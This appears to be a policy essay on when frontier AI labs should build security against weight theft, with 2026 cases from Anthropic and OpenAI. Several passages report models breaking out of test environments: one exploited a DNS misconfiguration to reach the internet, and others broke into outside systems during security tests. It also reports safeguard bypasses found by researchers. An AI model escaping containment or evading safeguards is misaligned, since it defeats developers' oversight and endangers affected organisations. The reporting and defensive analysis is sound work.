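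In early 2027 China steals Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain responds by closing many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. Its next model takes up about ten terabytes, so a similar theft would now take about three months at roughly 1.3 megabytes per second. That rate is close to the cap of one megabyte per second in the earlier examples. The fix is quick and does little harm to research, but OpenBrain makes it only after the theft.

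Outsiders can't check this forecast directly because developers keep their security levels private. Its starting point looks about right, judging by Thiergart's 2025 guess about frontier labs, and Anthropic's admission about state attackers in August 2026 also fits the scenario. Anthropic was ahead of the scenario's fictional lab in limiting outgoing data, since its cap dates from May 2025. The scenario places the theft in 2027, so it is too early to judge that part.

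If capability is advancing at 65% of the scenario's pace, labs have about 15 more months than OpenBrain had, but the extra time helps only labs that have already begun the slow security work.

### Reasons to wait

An organisation that starts early may build the wrong thing. In 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate for a quantum-safe standard, in 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*. Anyone who had relied on it alone would have had to start again. The SL5 draft is also not final. Thiergart and colleagues invite evidence that would change its requirements, and the answer to their open question about long-distance links could determine whether a lab should build one large site or several small ones.

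The timing rule can include this risk. Suppose a building costs $500 million, and there is a 30% chance that the requirements change next year and waste $100 million of it. Waiting a year saves $30 million on average. In the illustrative case, waiting also adds six months of expected exposure, so it is worthwhile only if the lab estimates the harm from a month of exposure at less than $5 million. Its estimate may well be too low, since others would bear much of the harm from a theft.

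Cloudflare shows how to start early without committing to one design. It began preparing in 2019 and turned on quantum-safe encryption for all the websites it serves in 2022, two years before the standards were final. It could do this because software is easy to replace. The NCSC advises organisations to choose systems that can switch between encryption methods, an approach called cryptographic agility. A lab can similarly choose racks and encryption devices that it can replace later, but it has little scope to do this with its walls.

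Starting early may also slow research, if a lab imposes restrictions on its staff before any model requires them. The NCSC accepts that an organisation may decide to tolerate a risk and leave a system as it is. A lab could reasonably do the same for a model whose theft would cause little harm, provided it makes that decision deliberately and openly.

The opposite danger is waiting for a disaster to justify the expense. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* quotes Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, on policymakers' habit of funding security after an incident: "If we do that in this case, we lose." He meant that later upgrades can't protect messages a spy has already recorded. Similarly, upgrading security after AI model weights are stolen doesn't get them back.

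### What optionality can and can't do

Nevo argues that SL5 optionality doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because it separates building the tools from using them. He wrote in 2025 that if national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems, the United States would still be years from being able to do it.

A lab can also keep its options open by committing its money in stages. Suppose the 36-month project begins with 12 months of design that cost $25 million, followed by $475 million of construction and equipment. If the lab starts the design now, it keeps the earliest finish date while risking only 5% of the money in the first year. It can then check the forecasts again before committing the rest.

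In the illustrative case, if the threshold hasn't arrived by month 12, the chance that it arrives before month 36 falls from 50% to 37.5%. That is still far above 10%, so a first year without the threshold wouldn't justify stopping. To stop, the lab would need strong evidence of a slowdown.

Staging works less well for construction, because a lab has to pay for a shielded data centre to have the option of using it. The lab could recover some of the cost by running ordinary work there until it needs SL5. But after two years of looser access rules, the building might contain hidden listening devices or altered machines, and the lab would have to search it before relying on it.

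The option also takes time to switch on. If that takes six months and the lab decides on the day a model crosses the threshold, it is exposed for six months. To avoid this, the lab has to decide while the model is still below the threshold.

### Triggers below the threshold

When capability forecasts disagree, a lab can promise to begin switching on the protection at an early trigger, a capability level below the threshold where the protection is needed. Getting from the trigger to the threshold should take at least as long as finishing the work.

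Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, and that the length of task models can manage doubles every four months. A six-month upgrade should then start when models can manage tasks of about 57 hours, one and a half doublings below the threshold. A 36-month upgrade should start nine doublings below it, at about 19 minutes. If the length doubled every seven months instead, the two triggers would be about 88 hours and 4.5 hours.

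Leading models have already passed both 19 minutes and 4.5 hours. A trigger can therefore work for the last six months of switching on SL5, but it comes too late for buildings and new chips, so a lab has to use forecasts to choose when to start those.

Anthropic's 2025 upgrade to ASL-3 followed something like an early trigger. For the next level of biological and chemical risk, the company promises to extend its protections "if and when" it determines that a model has reached that level. Waiting is far less risky here than it would be for a protection the lab had yet to build, because the promised protections are at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones it already runs.

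AI labs should get better warning of new capabilities than cryptographers get of quantum breakthroughs. Cloudflare thinks quantum researchers have begun to withhold crucial details, so outsiders may not see a breakthrough coming, whereas an AI lab can test its own models, including partly trained ones. Those tests can still miss a sudden jump in capability between generations, so a trigger for starting upgrades needs some margin.

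Setting the trigger too low also has a cost, because the lab then works under SL5 restrictions before it needs to. The timing rule also applies to switching on SL5, which has a lead time of six months. If a month of restrictions costs the lab $10 million and it still puts the cost of a month of exposure at $20 million, it should begin switching on SL5 once it thinks a model is more likely than not to cross the threshold within six months.

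## Models that were ready before their protections in 2026

An early trigger helps only if the developer sees the threshold coming. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that a model they had already trained could break into well-protected software. Both then limited who could use the models' hacking abilities and paused some of their own work, mostly for two to nine weeks. They spent that time mainly on preventing customers from misusing the models and the models from acting without permission. Some of the pauses also followed incidents that summer, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, in which several developers' models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

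### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. According to its system card, the document it publishes with each major model, Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help.

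In early April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes the company's explanation that it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The restriction went beyond what Anthropic's scaling policy required.

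The restriction may have failed on its first day. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of people in a private online forum who got access on the day of the announcement. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess the model's location. About two weeks later they still had access, though they had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. The reports describe people using the model on someone else's servers, not copying its weights.

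On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which had Mythos-level abilities and what it called its strongest safeguards ever.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the design of the safeguards may explain part of the difference. Anthropic had said it wanted them to be both strong and precise. For Fable 5, it relied heavily on classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and replies) and set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic gave up some precision to release the model sooner. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had doubled the number of people working on the problem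 in the month before launch.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Retraining a classifier and satisfying the government took 19 days. A system for verifying users' nationality would have helped only if it had been built before the order.

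### Anthropic's hardening in the spring

Anthropic's protection for the weights had also fallen behind the model's capabilities. The system card described the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which include controls on weight theft, as at least as strong as those of ASL-3. But ASL-3 was never meant to stop states that target the company specifically, and Anthropic later wrote that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

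In early April, about six weeks after staff began using the model, the security team started a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also rotated out of training new models, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

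In two to three months, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding the weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It also made internal services verify each other's identity, retired some old systems and improved its monitoring of individual machines. The first two changes are quick improvements of the kind RAND recommends. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts kept permanent access, or how much traffic the exceptions to the block allow.

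This was faster than the seven months between Anthropic's detailed plan for ASL-3 and ASL-3's activation, probably because the company moved people off product work and was adding to controls it already had. It was also incomplete, since Anthropic still gives July 2027 as the date for a strong majority of its general hardening.

### Anthropic's paused training in the summer

The July incidents exposed a different weakness. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and outside testers had mistakenly left their test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

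Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for several weeks. Before resuming, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, block them before they run and alert a person. It also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests into stronger isolation. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had restarted, though some environments still needed manual review or a newer classifier.

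Anthropic said that its internal security had played no part in the July incidents. None of these measures was meant to prevent weight theft, although stronger isolation should make that harder too.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and stronger protection for the model's weights.

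OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the July incident. Under its 2025 framework, it should have halted all further development until it had a security standard for Critical models, but it halted only the work that fell short of the new controls. It could argue that these controls were that standard, though it was still planning to revise the framework.

OpenAI was still installing the controls after it announced them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety research first. It also required monitoring of every use of Astra with tools, and estimated that this kind of monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

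OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and the company released the model two days later. It limited the advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

By then, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a test that used known tricks for getting around safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model. Other layers of protection might catch some of the requests it did not refuse. OpenAI named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as two routes to severe harm from cyberattacks. It did not discuss the possibility that someone could steal the weights and run Astra without these safeguards.

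OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, comes closest to an answer. It lists checkpoint encryption among the company's internal measures. Encrypting saved copies doesn't protect weights while they are in use, and OpenAI did not mention confidential computing.

### A second pause at OpenAI

The August controls failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had designed the controls so that one compromised program or service could not by itself open a path to the internet. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account, puts the stoppage at 11 days.

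A gap that lets a model reach the internet can also let data out, so it matters for theft as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company continuously searches for such gaps by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access.

On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The concern was unauthorised behaviour, not theft. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

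Meta also delayed a Muse model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns as the reason, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. Such a delay is useful for scheduling only if the company also explains what it added in the meantime.

### A delay before training

The case most closely related to weight theft came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the six-week delay partly to set up computing systems that would better protect the weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest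 frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it.

This is the only case here in which a developer delayed creating the weights to protect them better. The earlier pauses began after the models existed and could already be stolen. But a six-week delay removes at most six weeks of exposure, about 4% of the 37 months that the hypothetical lab in the earlier example needed for a secure site with existing chips.

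### How much the companies did in weeks

| What the company held back | For how long | Main protections added | Protection against weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of a Mythos-level model | About nine weeks, to 9 June | Classifiers against misuse | Separate hardening effort, begun in April |
| Fable 5, after the US order | 19 days | A better classifier | None reported |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, partly resumed by 31 August | Classifier against escapes | Indirect, through isolation |
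| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Isolation, network controls, monitoring | Indirect, through isolation |
| Release of Astra, counted from the 7 August warning | 27 days | Stronger refusals, monitoring | Encrypted checkpoints and unspecified controls |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | "Additional safeguards" | None reported |
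| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Six weeks, possibly longer | Staff moved to safety and security | New computing systems |

All the measures in the table that companies finished were software, changes to access rules or staff reassignments. No company reported opening a shielded building or installing a redesigned chip during a pause, which fits the evidence that those take years.

The durations also understate how long the protections took. Both companies restarted work in stages, so a two-week pause covers only the time until the first jobs could safely resume. OpenAI's remaining Astra jobs had still not resumed 11 days after it announced the controls. Both companies were also extending monitoring and isolation they already had, so a developer without them would need longer.

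Limiting who can use a model does little to protect its weights. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its partners through its own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights were probably stored on several companies' computers, as they would have been after a general release. A model that only employees can use needs the same protection, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system internal does not remove the risks.

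### Protection against states

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claimed, when it resumed work or released a model, that it could stop a leading state from stealing the weights. Anthropic admitted in its August Risk Report that it couldn't yet do this. The companies' announcements name no RAND security level, and press accounts of Amodei's November essay mention no claim of protection against such theft.

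When Astra and Fable 5 went on sale, their makers' strongest published safeguards were against misuse by users, and there was much less public information about safeguards against theft.

### What the companies chose to disclose

Reports of the November delay differ on basic details. InfoCity's Russian-language *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) says that Anthropic moved more than 100 specialists to security and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities, while HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* refers only to dozens of employees. These reports would give very different estimates of how many people a six-week security upgrade needs. Scripps News also reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models, whereas CyberScoop describes only the six-week delay.

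The companies also decide which failures to look for. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the company's July disclosures concerned an April incident that had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A developer that can miss its own model's break-ins for that long could also miss a careful thief.

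Announcing a delay can also be good for business. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei described the delays as costly, which can also be true. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone how much work Anthropic gave up, and they have no comparable account from developers that found a similar gap and said nothing.

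## What a developer can do when capability comes first

Anthropic and OpenAI resumed work within weeks in 2026 because they were adding software and rules. If the missing protection is instead a shielded site or a redesigned chip, a model could stay exposed for years. A lab in that position has several options, most of which work better together.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, fewer users

A lab can start by deleting spare copies of the weights and cutting the number of people who can access them, two steps that RAND treated as urgent. These steps mainly stop criminals and dishonest employees, and they slow down state attackers. They also slow research until the lab replaces the tools that need direct access to the weights.

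A lab can also choose its customers. In 2024, Anthropic described plans for access tiers, in which it would check a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its project before relaxing any safeguards. A limited release keeps most amateurs and criminals from misusing the model through the lab's own service. It also gives defenders a head start, which was Anthropic's reason for offering Mythos Preview to organisations that fix software flaws. The lab gives up revenue and has to trust its partners to guard their accounts. A limited release protects the weights only if the lab also runs the model in fewer places, and a partner that runs the model on its own machines adds another copy of the weights.

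### Why internal use doesn't remove the risk of theft

Keeping a model inside the company goes further, because outsiders can no longer misuse it through the service or train a rival on its answers. But the weights still sit on computers that staff use every day. RAND's 2024 study analysed five settings in which weights need protection, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public service, and deployment on customers' premises. Internal use removes the two that involve customers, but a spy who controls an engineer's account can still reach the weights in the other three.

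Internal tools can be the weaker point. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic warns that they are less restricted than its products. It recommends that developers of the most capable models adopt controls strong enough to constrain even their chief executives.

Internal use can also shorten the time left for security work. Suppose a lab expects to cross its next threshold in 24 months and to have a secure site in 37, leaving 13 months of exposure. If the model makes the lab's research a third faster, the lab will cross the threshold at month 18 and the exposure will grow to 19 months.

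### Deleting the weights

A lab could delete the weights. This stops every class of attacker from stealing them, provided the lab finds every copy and nobody has already taken one. But the lab loses what it spent on training and anything the model could have done for its customers or security team.

Offline storage keeps most of the benefit. The lab encrypts one copy of the model, disconnects it from every network and splits the key among several people, so that no single person can unlock it. When the secure site opens, the lab can bring the model back.

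Deleting a model also leaves its training recipe in code, documents and researchers' memories, and the recipe gets cheaper to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a roughly threefold drop each year. If that trend continued and hardware prices stayed the same, a model that cost $300 million in computing to train would cost about $100 million a year later and $33 million the year after. Someone who had stolen the recipe could then rebuild the deleted model.

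### Protecting the method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more useful. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have improved each new generation of their own models. The thief would still have needed computing power, data and good engineers, or a buyer who had them.

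The RAND team defined five security levels for insights, to supplement the protection of the weights. A lab that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights can aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Weak protection for the weights would still put both at risk, because weights reveal some of the methods behind them.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that people see only the research they need:

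- **Level 2:** Teams informally limit who hears about sensitive work.
- **Level 3:** The company defines formal compartments, lists who may enter each one and labels its documents.
- **Level 4:** Encryption separates the compartments, so a planted spy can reach only one.
- **Level 5:** Nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments. Staff work only at approved sites, with limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site.

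The 20 experts RAND consulted thought attacks through people were highly feasible even for amateurs, so Level 2 is worth adopting at once. The higher levels are much more expensive, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. RAND takes no position on which insights a lab should keep secret. Secrecy also has a downside for others, since a technique that makes models safer does more good if every developer can use it.

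### Moving the model to a small secure site

Nevo suggested that government pilot sites could house models in an emergency if they turn out to need protection, and RAND recommends small, highly secure sites for emergencies, among other uses. To use one, a lab would encrypt the finished weights, carry them there on a physical drive and wipe its other copies. Staff would send in questions and receive text through a capped link. At the cap of three kilobytes per second discussed earlier, the link could send out about 69 million tokens a day, or 138,000 for each of 500 researchers. That is plenty for reading a model's answers and plans, but far too little for a public service.

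This is the only option here that might protect a working model against a leading state, though nobody has yet shown that a site can stop a top-priority operation. It has two main drawbacks besides the lost customers. Moving the weights doesn't recover anything a thief copied during training, and the site has to exist already, because a lab that asks for one on the day it discovers the problem will probably wait a year or more.

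Government ownership would spread the cost, since one site could serve several developers. But it would put rival companies' best models in one place, making the site a more valuable target. Each lab would also give the state some control over its most valuable asset, and foreign researchers might not be allowed in. A lab should negotiate these terms before it needs the site.

### Asking the state for intelligence and staff

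Foreign spies are the attackers a company understands least. Agencies that track them can warn a lab about particular attackers, lend it specialists who imitate them, and vet key employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need the top security levels to explore partnerships with these agencies early, and Nevo and Anthropic have asked for faster security clearances. Warnings can start quickly if a few staff already hold clearances. Otherwise, the wait is about eight months.

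Closer ties also give the state more influence over the lab. A government can intervene without them, though, as the US did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5.

### Pausing alone

A pause works best before training, because there is no new model to steal. If a lab instead stops using a finished model, the weights are still on its servers until it moves them into offline storage. Either way, the lab gives up part of its lead. If its nearest rival is four months behind, a four-month pause uses up the whole lead and covers only about a tenth of the 37 months the secure site takes.

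Anthropic once promised to accept that cost. Its original policy implied that it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic promised to delay in only two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
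- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It then delays until its own protections are at least as good.

This leaves out the situation a lab in a race is most likely to face, where a rival is close behind and has poor security.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one laboratory study of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished. Governments had acted slowly, so a developer that paused could not expect them to make others pause too. If careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

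It also argued that one company might find the strictest protections impossible, and quoted RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The argument from RAND is weaker than it looks, because RAND was describing SL5, while Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry stop at roughly SL4. Someone who valued the old promise could also say that if adequate protection is out of reach, a lab should stop.

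thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it more honest to break them openly than to do so silently later. In a personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair point about the old text, but it also means that the original promise was weaker than many readers believed, and that readers should discount the new ones in the same way.

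Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic writes in the July text that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations. The November delay to pre-training, which Anthropic announced as a voluntary step, shows that this can happen.

In July, Anthropic also changed what counts as highly capable. A model now qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. The second test would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress slowed enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Such a model could still be well worth stealing, and the promise to delay might not apply to it.

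Amodei (2026) resumed the argument in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he said he believes developers can build it safely. Anthropic would stop, he said, if it came to believe that they couldn't. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply only to a pause they don't join, and that the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei assumes. He asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also saw no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that AI could no longer be built safely.

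A pause does the most to prevent theft when the lab is well ahead, because its weights are then the ones worth stealing. If a rival has an equally good model and weaker security, a state can steal that model instead, so a pause by one lab achieves little. Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads therefore applies when a pause would help most against theft, provided the company can tell that it is in the lead.

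### Slowing down with rivals

A joint slowdown avoids the main drawback of pausing alone. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing a policy framework on the speed of research.

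For example, a developer can wait before letting a much more powerful model help build its successor. Nolan reports that Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. If a lab would otherwise train six generations of models while it built a secure site, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months to that period, and 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks.

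A slowdown gives all participants time to build their security, though it doesn't directly stop any attacker. Anthropic also argues that developers under a credible shared safety regime don't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. That would be a risky assumption about a rival state, which could sign an agreement and keep spying.

Checking compliance creates a security problem, because evaluators with the same access as employees are additional insiders, and compartmentalisation is meant to limit what any insider can see. According to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

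### Continuing and disclosing the gap

A lab can also keep working and tell the public what protection is missing. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if other developers' models make its contribution look small. If it justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The policy also covers models that only staff use, if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones.

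Anthropic hopes that publicising the gaps will lead to better policy. Disclosure does not prevent theft by itself, so its value depends on whether someone can act on it, and too much detail could help a thief. thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but worries that a developer could write a report that satisfies the law but reveals little.

### Choosing by the length of the gap

The table entries are judgements based on the lead times in earlier sections. They assume that the lab keeps building the missing protection throughout.

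| Choice | Gap of weeks | Gap of about a year | Gap of several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and people | Start at once | Keep, and replace tools that need direct access | Keep, but a leading state may still get in |
| Protecting the method | Limit who hears about sensitive work | Add formal compartments | Build isolated compartments |
| Selected users | Workable | Workable with vetted partners | Helps against misuse, does little against theft |
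| Internal use only | Workable | Costly, and may bring the next threshold closer | Hard to sustain while rivals sell similar models |
| Small secure site | Only if it is already open | Only if construction is well advanced | Best option for a model the lab wants to keep using |
| State intelligence and staff | Warnings, if some staff hold clearances | New clearances and outside testers | Probably essential for SL5 |
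| Pausing alone, with weights in offline storage | Good option | Only with a lead of about a year | Rivals would probably overtake the lab |
| Joint slowdown | Too slow to negotiate | Possible if talks are well advanced | Worth the effort, if the parties can check compliance |
| Continuing and disclosing | Acceptable for a small gap | Only alongside other measures | Poor substitute for protection |
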